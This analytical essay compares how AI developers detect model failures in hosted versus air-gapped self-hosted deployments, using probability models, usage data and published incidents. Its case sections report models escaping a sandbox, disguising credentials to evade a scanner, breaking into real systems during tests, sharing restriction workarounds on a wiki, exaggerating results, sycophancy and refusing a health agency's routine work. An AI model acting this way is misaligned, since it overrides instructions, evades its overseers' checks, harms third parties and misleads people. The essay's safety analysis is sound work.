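A simple model shows how these losses combine. Take one wrong answer at one site and ask how likely it is to lead to a corrected model running there within a year. The chance is

P = n × r × d × f × i

where

- n is the chance that somebody notices the mistake
- r is the chance that word of it then reaches the developer
- d is the chance that the developer finds the cause
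- f is the chance that the developer produces a fix
- i is the chance that the fix is running at the site by the end of the year.

Each of these is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier steps have, so multiplying them does not assume the steps are independent.

The table applies this to the pharmacist's missed drug interaction. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Hosted service | Air-gapped hospital |
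|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices (n) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Word reaches the developer (r) | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| The developer finds the cause (d) | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| The developer produces a fix (f) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The fix is running within a year (i) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| All five (P) | 0.067 | 0.001 |

A pharmacist is equally likely to notice the mistake with the hosted service or at the military hospital. On the hospital's air-gapped network, reporting it takes clearance, effort and a willingness to admit the mistake to outsiders, and the developer then gets less detail. The overall chance is about 7% for the hosted service and 0.1% for the military hospital, a 70-fold difference. Reporting accounts for a factor of 20, installation for a factor of two and diagnosis for a factor of 1.75.

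Because the numbers are multiplied, the lowest one offers the most room for improvement. Raising the hospital's chance of reporting from 2% to 12% would make the whole loop six times as likely to succeed, while raising its chance of installing a fix from 50% to 60% would make it only 1.2 times as likely. Even if the hospital were certain to install the fix, the loop's chance of success would only double, to 0.2%. The ranking could change with other numbers, but installation would be the better target only if reporting were far more common than this.

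The model leaves out delay. Suppose the same wrong answer comes up twice a month. If the military hospital installs the fix six months after everybody else, twelve more patients are exposed to the mistake, but the fix would still appear in the table as a success.

### How hosted customers protect everyone else

If hosted customers use the same weights as the hospital, one of them may find the fault first. Suppose that 50 hosted users encounter the same missed interaction during the year, each with a 12% chance (0.3 × 0.4) of noticing it and getting a report to the developer. If they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.88⁵⁰, or over 99%. The developer then has a 56% chance (0.7 × 0.8) of finding the cause and producing a fix, and the hospital has a 50% chance of installing it. The hospital's chance of protection is therefore about 28%, compared with 0.1% when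 it had to discover the fault by itself.

The hospital's main problem now is installing new versions promptly, which could double its protection. If the hospital also reported the fault, that would add almost nothing. Reporting matters most for faults that appear only on the closed network, perhaps because of its unusual records system. The number of such faults depends on how closely self-hosted use resembles hosted use.

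The protection also depends on having enough hosted users. If only five of them ran into the fault, the chance that the developer heard about it would fall to 47%, and the hospital's chance of protection would fall to about 13%. A bank that moves its model in-house to protect its clients' secrets may be right to do so, but the move slightly reduces everyone else's protection.

A partial blind spot therefore does not refute OpenAI's argument. Gradual release can make both hosted and self-hosted customers safer, as long as the developer sees a lot of use and many faults are common to both groups. OpenAI also does not rely on learning from customers alone. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it says that developers should have to document safety in a structured way before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training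 by trial and reward). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists alignment (training a model to behave as intended), sandboxing (confining it to a closed environment), safeguards that block requests, and monitoring. Only the results of alignment training come with a copy of the weights, so a self-hosting customer has to supply the other three.

The argument supports closed deployments much less than hosted ones. A developer might reasonably accept some risk in a hosted release because it expects to learn from it. It learns very little from shipping the same weights to an air-gapped network, so it needs another justification, such as a long period of hosted use in which serious surprises have become rare. This is a good reason to host a model first and hand over its weights later. OpenAI took similar care with its long-running model, restricting it to limited internal use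 while it looked for problems.

### Stronger models and the critics

OpenAI also expects lessons from today's models to help make much stronger ones safe. Some lessons do carry over. For example, OpenAI filtered the training data for later models with classifiers it had built to detect violations of its content policy. But it calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems. Self-hosting leaves the developer with fewer lessons, but it has little direct effect on whether they carry over. A lesson from hosted use is just as relevant to the next model wherever that model runs.

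In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, but rejects the assumption that progress will stay continuous. He expects abrupt "phase changes", after which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threats. The danger would be greatest if added capability both defeated the safety methods and made their failure more harmful. Even a developer that had read every prompt sent to the weaker model could be unprepared for such a change.

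A stricter critic would reject iterative deployment for such models. If the first serious failure could cause irreversible harm on a huge scale, observing it clearly would help little, because nobody would get the chance to apply the lesson. OpenAI's hope of avoiding "one shot" situations depends on milder versions of the same failure appearing first. That has been reasonable to expect for spam and factual mistakes, but it is much less so for a model that can hide its intentions, since the model could behave well the whole time the developer was learning from it.

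Mowshowitz also points to drawbacks of deployment that monitoring would not remove. ChatGPT's release set off a surge of interest in and spending on language models, and making a model available can help competitors copy it. A developer might learn a great deal about its own model by releasing it and still leave the world less time to prepare for the next one.

OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that the risks of deployment could come to outweigh the benefits, and said that it would then significantly change its plans, but it did not name a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks that releasing models step by step is worthwhile only if developers also use the experience to judge when to stop. He would allow faster experiments with closed models than with open ones, because the developer can switch a closed model off. A developer cannot switch off a model that runs on a customer's own machines. If it sent weights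 to 40 air-gapped networks in March and realised in June that this was a mistake, it could cancel the next release, but all 40 copies would keep running until the customers turned them off.

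## What past deployments taught, and through which channels

In the military hospital example, the weakest step in the loop was reporting a failure to the developer. The numbers in that example were invented, but since 2022 developers have published real cases that give some idea of how they learn of failures. They have learned of them through logs on their own servers, users' ratings, public complaints, outside researchers and their own use of their models. Only some of these channels remain when a customer runs the model itself.

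### Misuse found in stored logs

When OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to outside programmers in June 2020, one of its main worries was influence operations, covert campaigns to sway public opinion. People had written long misleading articles by hand in earlier campaigns, so OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output. It later learned from a pilot study that such limits had little effect on how often customers broke its rules, and came to think that short posts promoting misleading content could be the greater danger. OpenAI also stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3 for other purposes, including sending medical spam and acting out racist fantasies.

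OpenAI reviewed what customers planned to build and ran its own system for detecting misuse, which it first designed to look for problems such as political deception and malware. As real cases came in, it changed what the system looked for and improved its policies where they had not clearly covered a type of misuse. It also wrote new tests because the existing academic ones often did not reflect the misuse it was seeing.

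OpenAI would probably have missed nearly all of this if customers had run GPT-3 themselves. People who received the spam might have complained, but they could not have known which model wrote it. The racist role-play would have stayed on the user's computer. OpenAI might well have kept limiting the length of articles.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered an espionage campaign that used Claude Code, its programming agent. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group attacked roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

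The group told Claude that it worked for legitimate security firms and was testing defences. It also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. At the attack's peak, the group made thousands of requests, at several per second. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, investigators traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, and notified victims and the authorities.

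Anthropic then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks, started building prototypes of systems that would give earlier warning, and developed new ways of investigating large operations. It also learned that Claude often exaggerated its success to the attackers, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. Victims could not have learned this from their own records, because the exaggerations were in Claude's reports to the attackers.

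If the group had run a model on its own servers, the model's developer would have had no activity to detect. The victims might have noticed intruders, but the attackers relied mostly on common open-source tools, which would have given little clue to which model was involved. A break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, shows how hard it can be for a victim to trace an attack. OpenAI's models got into its systems on 11 July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the platform shut them out two days later and announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible.

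Logs can also expose an operation through its routine work. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian influence operation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) explains that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

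The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material with its models. Other operations have exposed themselves through similar requests. KPBS (2025) described one whose operators had ChatGPT write a performance review of their own work, and the procedures in it closely matched what OpenAI had observed on social media. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another group that revealed its thinking about operational security by having ChatGPT polish work reports.

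Some of the Russian operation's false stories spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials, which could have happened wherever the model ran. An editor might also have discovered that one of the Iranian journalists did not exist. But without the operators' requests to ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had little reason to connect the false stories with its model or with each other.

OpenAI banned the accounts and informed the authorities. This may have disrupted the propaganda operations, but bans alone do not make the next model safer.

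This kind of detection also depends on the culprits using a hosted model. In a passage quoted by CISO2CISO, OpenAI called it a paradox that a malware author's use of its models gave the company a chance to disrupt the threat early. A more careful author might have used an open-weight model. Operators can also divide their work between different companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions a probable Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. An operation that wrote its internal reports with a model on its own server and used ChatGPT only for translation would leave much less for OpenAI to find.

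Even when a developer has complete logs, somebody has to examine them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up with the disturbing ones. Self-hosting deprives the developer of the logs, but the developer would not necessarily have learned from all of them.

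### User ratings and complaints about GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged them to act on impulse. User ratings helped cause this tendency to please, which researchers call sycophancy.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to make higher-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several signals, such as correctness and safety. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes in the update, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

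Ratings then helped the fault get through testing. OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The group seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts.

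OpenAI finished releasing the new version on Friday, 25 April. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts users' complaints that the model had become obsequious. OpenAI was also watching early usage and other internal signals, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

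Users both approved of the model and complained about it, possibly because a rating usually concerns a single answer, whereas a complaint can concern a pattern. Someone might enjoy hearing that their business plan is brilliant and become suspicious only after hearing the same about the next five. This fits with OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

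OpenAI decided to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to its testers' impressions and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. It also recognised how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier.

OpenAI would probably have heard about the flattery even if every customer had run the model on its own machines. A user can report that a model praises everything without revealing what it praised. The military pharmacist, for example, could tell a vendor's engineer, or a friend who uses the same model at home, without disclosing a patient's details. OpenAI might have taken longer to hear about it, though, because ChatGPT's users all received the new version at about the same time and could compare their experiences.

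If customers had hosted the model themselves, OpenAI would have had to leave the repair to them, and some might not have kept the old weights. OpenAI would also have had no thumbs-up data from them to train on, which would have removed one of the suspected causes of the problem. More feedback is not always better, since in this case a few testers who could say what bothered them were a better guide than a large number of clicks.

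### Failures in developers' own use and tests

OpenAI was in much the same position as a self-hosting customer when its long-running model misbehaved, since it was running the model for its own staff. In one case, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model. It had been told to post results only on Slack, but the contest required a public entry on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and posted the entry. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner. Earlier models had usually stopped at such barriers.

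OpenAI credits the discovery to limited, monitored use. It added tests and monitoring. It also trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, because it had found that models became worse at this as tasks went on.

A self-hosting customer with similar monitoring could have noticed the same things. In the scanner case, the model explained what it was doing in its comments to the user, but OpenAI would have needed the customer to pass this on. The GitHub entry was public, but the other contestants who saw it used the idea in their own entries and had no way of knowing that the model had been told to keep it private.

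Anthropic's experience shows how long a failure can go unnoticed in a developer's own records. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation and retrieve secret information. Within a day of starting, it found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had left some of the tests connected to the internet, although the models were told they had no internet access.

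The earliest of these incidents dated from April, about three months before. In one incident, Claude obtained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. The evidence was already on file, but the search began only after another company's disclosure prompted it.

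The first search also missed a fourth break-in, from January. Staff discovered it in August through runs they came across while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, using an automated first pass to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other cases of similar severity.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the model, because Claude repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic revised that view in September, after researchers restarted the models from points in the stored records and changed the evidence available to them. Stronger hints that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the behavior of Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious package. It stopped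 only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

Under the revised diagnosis, the network was not the only problem, so disconnecting it would not have been enough. Anthropic also added tests for recklessness and biased reasoning, including a hacking exercise that a model can solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

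If a security firm had run the same exercises on its own copy of Claude, with the same mistake in the network settings, the records would have been on the firm's servers and the victims would still have been unaware. The firm might also have hesitated to tell anyone that it had broken into a stranger's database. If it had sent Anthropic a short account saying that the model thought the whole thing was a simulation, Anthropic would probably have reached the same conclusion it did in July and had no way to correct it.

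### What outside researchers found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident on 4 August 2026. Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. This is an encouraging example of learning from use outside the developer's control. The institute had records of the test, staff who could interpret them and a reason to report the incident, but few hospitals or banks have all three.

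Researchers without access to a developer's records can still find what a model leaves in public. On 4 September 2026, one group published about 18,000 posts from AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had been assigned ordinary web searches and had used an obscure German wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. According to *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the agents first succeeded in writing to the wiki on 24 May, visits from OpenAI's own internet addresses appeared on 21 and 22 June, and the activity then died out. Mowshowitz takes this as evidence that the company knew. But OpenAI's technical report of 26 August did not mention the wiki, and the public learned of it only when the researchers published the posts.

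Such posts would be just as public if the agents were running on a customer's server, though the agents might not identify themselves as clearly. Outside researchers can also find self-hosted models through documents, as happened with ChatBIT, a Chinese military chatbot based on Meta's open-weight Llama. They are much less likely to find a model that works only on an internal network.

*OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reported that at the end of September, two months after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was still trying to establish everything its agents had done. The company had just announced that the agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, and researchers were reporting other activity that had not been public before.

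### A tally of six published cases

The table counts the six main cases by the channel that did most to reveal them. The last column is a judgement about what would have happened if a customer had been running the model.

| Case | Main channel | Would the developer have found out about a self-hosted model? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of GPT-3, reported in 2022 | Stored logs | Probably not |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy, 2025 | Public complaints and other user feedback | Probably, but it could not have restored the old version itself |
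| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Stored logs | Probably not, even if victims noticed the break-ins |
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Developer's own use | Only if the customer reported it |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Stored logs of the developer's own tests | Only if the tester reported it |
| Russian and Iranian influence operations, 2026 | Stored logs | Probably not, even if others exposed the false stories |

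Stored logs were the main channel in four of the six cases, or three if the break-ins during Anthropic's tests count as the developer's own use. Neither user ratings nor outside researchers were the main channel in any case. User ratings did harm in the GPT-4o case before they helped, and outside researchers made the wiki incident public.

This sample includes only what companies chose to publish, so it probably makes logs look more important and more reliable than they are. Companies employ teams to search logs for misuse and write reports about what they catch. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, covers eight months and seven kinds of harm, and Anthropic disrupted the activity in every case the report describes. The report could not include operations that Anthropic never noticed. Complaints that customers settle with a support engineer are also unlikely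 to become public reports. Companies also have an interest in appearing vigilant, and the wiki incident suggests that they do not always volunteer less flattering cases.

Developers presumably make many small corrections based on logs and never write them up, which biases the tally somewhat in the other direction. On balance, though, the tally is more likely to overstate than to understate the share of lessons that a developer would miss if customers hosted its models themselves. It doesn't measure how many failures occur on customers' own machines, since a developer can't publish a case it has never heard about.

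### Coordinated misuse and odd behaviour

The cases do support a distinction that is less sensitive to this bias. Developers find coordinated misuse mostly by linking accounts and requests in their logs, because the people involved are trying to avoid attention and can make each request look ordinary. But odd model behaviour often happens to honest users, who have no reason to hide it and can describe it to the developer wherever the model runs, if they are allowed to talk about it.

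A reporting duty would therefore do little about deliberate misuse by the customer, because a spy or propagandist with a private copy of a model would ignore the duty. How much this matters depends on who has the copy. A bank with a model in its own data centre is an unlikely base for an espionage campaign, and it can use its own logs to catch employees who misuse the model. The risk is greater with open-weight models, because anyone can download them.

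A duty to report odd behaviour is more likely to work, but somebody must first notice the behaviour, and the pharmacist's missed drug interaction did not look odd. Agents make noticing harder because they can work for hours with nobody watching. The test runs in which Claude broke into real systems each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no user there to complain. As customers give agents longer tasks, more odd behaviour will probably appear only in the customers' logs, which they will have to search before they have anything to report.

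## Whether hosted traffic predicts failures in self-hosted use

Hosted users can protect a self-hosting hospital only from faults they run into themselves. The number of faults they catch for the hospital depends on what each group uses the model for and how often the model fails at each use.

### One model, two failure rates

Suppose a developer sorts all requests into kinds of use, such as writing code, translating letters and checking prescriptions. The overall failure rate is

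F = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₖrₖ

where each s is one use's share of the traffic and each r is the rate at which the model fails at that use. Even if the r's are the same everywhere, the shares vary from customer to customer.

A model might fail at a certain task once in 1,000 tries. If that task makes up 0.01% of hosted traffic, it adds 0.0001 × 0.001, or 1 in 10 million, to the hosted failure rate. If it makes up 30% of the traffic on a self-hosted system, it adds 0.3 × 0.001, or 3 in 10,000, to the failure rate there. The same model is therefore 3,000 times as likely to fail in this way on a request to the self-hosted system.

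The failure would still happen on a large hosted service. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that deployed models process billions of requests a day, and one billion requests would produce about 100 of these failures. They would be hard to find, because a random sample of a million hosted requests would include only about 100 of the relevant kind and would have roughly a 10% chance of containing even one failure. The self-hosting customer could expect three failures in its first 10,000 requests.

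### What a clean sample can rule out

When a developer checks a sample and finds no failures, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the true failure rate. If the model fails at rate p, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n independent tries without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 3/n. Similarly, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) states that a failure with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations.

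The ceiling applies only to the mix of uses in the sample. In 100,000 hosted conversations, the rare use from the example would appear about ten times. If none of those ten failed, the developer could rule out only failure rates above about 26% for that use. If that use made up 30% of a self-hosted system's traffic, the system could be failing on nearly 8% of all its requests without contradicting the hosted sample. If the use never appeared in the sample, the developer could not rule out even a 100% failure rate for it.

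The rule of three also holds only if somebody recognises every failure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. They assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, they could therefore rule out only kinds that occurred in more than about 0.003% of conversations. The rule of three would have given a ceiling about one-seventh as high. A missed drug interaction would need an even larger allowance, because an auditor without medical training could read the answer and see nothing wrong.

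### What people do with hosted models

AI developers publish the largest studies of hosted use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers ChatGPT's individual plans, and its *From asking to doing* (2026) describes the main patterns. Anthropic published studies of Claude in March and June 2026, the second of which also covered Cowork, a product for longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other work. Both companies use automated systems that label conversations and report totals, so researchers don't need to read anyone's chats.

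| Study | Sample | Leading uses | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on ChatGPT | Messages from July 2024 to September 2026 | Practical guidance, writing and seeking information | Enterprise accounts and Codex |
| Anthropic, March | 1 million conversations from one week in February 2026 | On the Claude.ai app, computing and mathematical tasks (35%) | Claude on other companies' clouds |
| Anthropic, June | Daily samples, including April and May 2026 | In chat and Cowork, explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%) | Claude on other companies' clouds |
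| Johnston and colleagues | Individual accounts, organisations' accounts and OpenAI staff, up to June 2026 | Software work in all three groups | OpenAI products other than Codex and ChatGPT |

The mix varies widely even among hosted customers. Johnston and colleagues found that 17.3% of organisational users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with fewer than 1% of individual users. Of the text generated across Codex and ChatGPT, Codex produced 63.3% for organisations, 16.5% for individuals and 99.8% for OpenAI's own staff. Johnston and colleagues argue that such large gaps would be surprising if use depended only on what the model can do. They point to differences in people's skills, managers' expectations and access to files and systems, all of which would also differ between a hosted customer and an air-gapped one.

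The mix of uses also changes over time. On Claude.ai, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes part of the change to school holidays and an influx of casual users.

None of these studies covers models that customers run themselves. Most of what is known about defence, health and banking comes from individual cases, which do not show each use's share of traffic. Claude Gov has its own test prompts, presumably because ordinary tests cover government work poorly. Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suggest that a model built for the general public can refuse a public health agency's routine work. OpenAI's *Introducing B2B Signals* found that finance teams at the company's hosted business customers use AI for analysis and calculation. Banks probably use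 in-house models for some of the same work, with more sensitive figures.

Customers' reasons for keeping data in-house also suggest what hosted samples lack. For example, work on privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports probably makes up a smaller share of hosted traffic than of self-hosted use.

Developers can also overestimate how well hosted traffic covers a category of use. Medical questions to Claude become more common at weekends, when people use it more for personal matters, so many of them probably come from patients and their relatives. Hosted conversations that match a pharmacist's tasks tend to be short. Anthropic reports that they involve about a twentieth as much text as conversations that match a statistical assistant's. The military hospital might connect the model to its patient records and have it review every prescription overnight. A usage study could reasonably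 classify both uses as pharmacy, but a developer that had seen 10,000 short questions about medicines would know little about how the overnight review goes wrong.

### Why the model may fail more often at the same task

So far, the failure rate for each use has been the same in both settings. Several features of self-hosted systems can change it.

Filters are the simplest case. Sheahan and Carroll measured OpenAI's models with the whole safety stack running, so their figures describe the model and its filters together. If the filters stop nine out of ten harmful answers, a customer who runs the weights without them will see ten times as many. The missing filters matter less for mistakes such as the missed drug interaction.

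The weights may differ too. Some government customers have their own versions, such as Claude Gov, which also has different safeguards. A bank that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its loan files creates a model that nobody else uses, and the developer's failure rates for the original may no longer apply. If a customer keeps running an unmodified model after hosted users move to a newer one, the developer collects little or no new evidence about the old model.

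Some failures depend on the customer's tools and data. During OpenAI's internal use of its long-running model, the model found that a computing resource it expected was missing. It logged in to other machines belonging to the same user and tried, unsuccessfully, to get into some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI judged the incident low in severity and could find no good reason for the model's behaviour. Chat conversations could not have revealed this fault, because it requires access to a network. A hospital's network has different machines, permissions and records, and the same tendency could do more damage there.

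Long tasks add to the risk because they give a model more chances to go wrong. Williams and colleagues note that one agent's run can involve hundreds of calls to outside tools. If each of 500 actions carried an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake, the run would have about a 5% chance of at least one. Real mistakes are not independent, and later actions may be riskier than early ones, since OpenAI found that its models lost track of instructions during long tasks. People also intervene less. The median Claude chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces a blog post has a single human prompt.

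But hosted users are catching up in their use of AI for long tasks. From the start of 2026 to June, the share of individual Codex users who asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Developers will therefore see many more long runs on their own servers, though mostly in programming and with tools that a hospital does not have.

### Forecasting failures from a limited sample

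Jones and colleagues have tried to predict failures that a small test would miss. A prompt that produced a safe answer once may produce a harmful one if somebody sends it again. They call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability, p. In practice, a few prompts with unusually high values of p account for much of the risk, so the researchers estimate how high the largest values will be in a larger set of prompts.

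They convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Among the highest-scoring prompts, the relationship between the score and its rarity is close to a straight line:

log(1/n) ≈ aψ + b

where 1/n is the fraction of prompts that score at least ψ. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to rarer prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts can thus give an estimate for the worst prompt in 100,000.

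When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information came within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough for a developer to see that a failure is coming. But the method assumes that later prompts come from the same mix as the test prompts, and the researchers did not study what happens when the mix changes. A developer can therefore use it to forecast failures in a hundred times as much hosted traffic, but not in a self-hosting hospital's traffic if the mix of prompts there is different. The hospital could run the method on its own prompts, since it has the weights and can sample as many responses to each prompt as it likes.

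Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took a more direct approach, using real ChatGPT conversations. They removed identifying details and deleted everything after one of the user's messages. A model awaiting release then wrote the next answer, and an automated grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded enterprise, API and Codex traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. Those exclusions remove much of the traffic that would most resemble a self-hosting customer's.

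The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 comparable cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases. OpenAI's usual test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in seven. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

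Most of the large errors came from technical differences between the simulation and the live service. Williams and colleagues estimate that without those differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. That is weak evidence that differences in traffic hardly matter, because the study compared ChatGPT users with other ChatGPT users a few months apart. Forecasts for self-hosted use could be worse, since OpenAI missed by a factor of 21 when simulating its own service and knows far less about a customer's technical setup.

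WildChat offers a better test of whether failures in one group's traffic predict those in another's. It is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, which people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models answer the last message in about 100,000 of them and compared the failure rates with those in recent ChatGPT traffic. For the three newest models, predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of roughly three on average, even though the conversations were two to three years old. For ordinary chat, then, other people's conversations are a useful guide to how often a model will fail.

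WildChat conversations were a much poorer guide to agents' behavior. In the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting what the model had completed, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. Most WildChat conversations are very short, and few involve tools. Hosted traffic may also be a poor guide to failures in self-hosted use, where private tools may be the main difference.

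Williams and colleagues also tried to reproduce agents' surroundings, using about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI's staff. A second model simulated the tools' replies. When a third model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones, it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the model simulating the tools the original session, a matching copy of the code, a database of earlier tool replies and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% that guessing would produce. OpenAI could supply all this because the systems were its own, but only the military hospital could supply the equivalent for its records system.

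Even a perfect simulation could miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues warn that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million. The failure in the earlier example has that rate in hosted traffic, but would occur 3 times in 10,000 on the self-hosted system.

### How much the two settings share

The example of a use with a 30% share understates the case for relying on hosted traffic. Ministries write memos and banks maintain software wherever their models run. Software work was the largest category for all three groups that Johnston and colleagues studied, though the groups differed in other ways. In Anthropic's figures from 2025, reported in eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, coding made up about 44% of API traffic and 36% of Claude.ai conversations, and administrative tasks were also frequent among businesses. In the June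 study, documents and reports were the most common product of work conversations, at 20%. All these figures describe hosted customers, but office work probably doesn't change completely when an organization runs the model on its own servers.

There is also direct evidence that a model's faults persist when its weights are used in a different setting. When GPT-5.1 answered the old WildChat prompts, it showed calculator hacking at a similar rate to real ChatGPT use. People had written those prompts to much earlier models, and the fault was new in GPT-5.1. A hospital running the same weights with a similar search tool would probably have had the problem too, and would have benefited from OpenAI's discovery.

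One kind of work can make up a small share of requests but cause a large share of failures. Suppose that 95% of a ministry's requests are ordinary office work, at which the model fails once in 10,000 tries, and 5% are specialised work, at which it fails once in 100. The specialised work would then cause about 84% of the failures. If the model were equally reliable at both, the specialised work would cause only 5%. To predict the ministry's failures, the developer therefore needs to know how often the model fails at specialised work, even if most requests are ordinary.

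For uses that exist in both settings, the customer could help a great deal just by telling the developer what share of its requests each use makes up. If 30% were of a certain kind, the developer could look for that kind in hosted traffic instead of sampling at random. Even a use that makes up only 0.01% of a billion daily hosted requests provides 100,000 examples a day. Checking 3,000 of them would give the developer a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 tries, and it could then put the customer's own shares into the formula. An army might consider even those percentages secret. When a use has no hosted equivalent, such as the overnight review in the hospital's own records system, the developer has no examples to search, so the hospital would have to test the model itself and pass on the results.

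## How uses of self-hosted models come to light from outside

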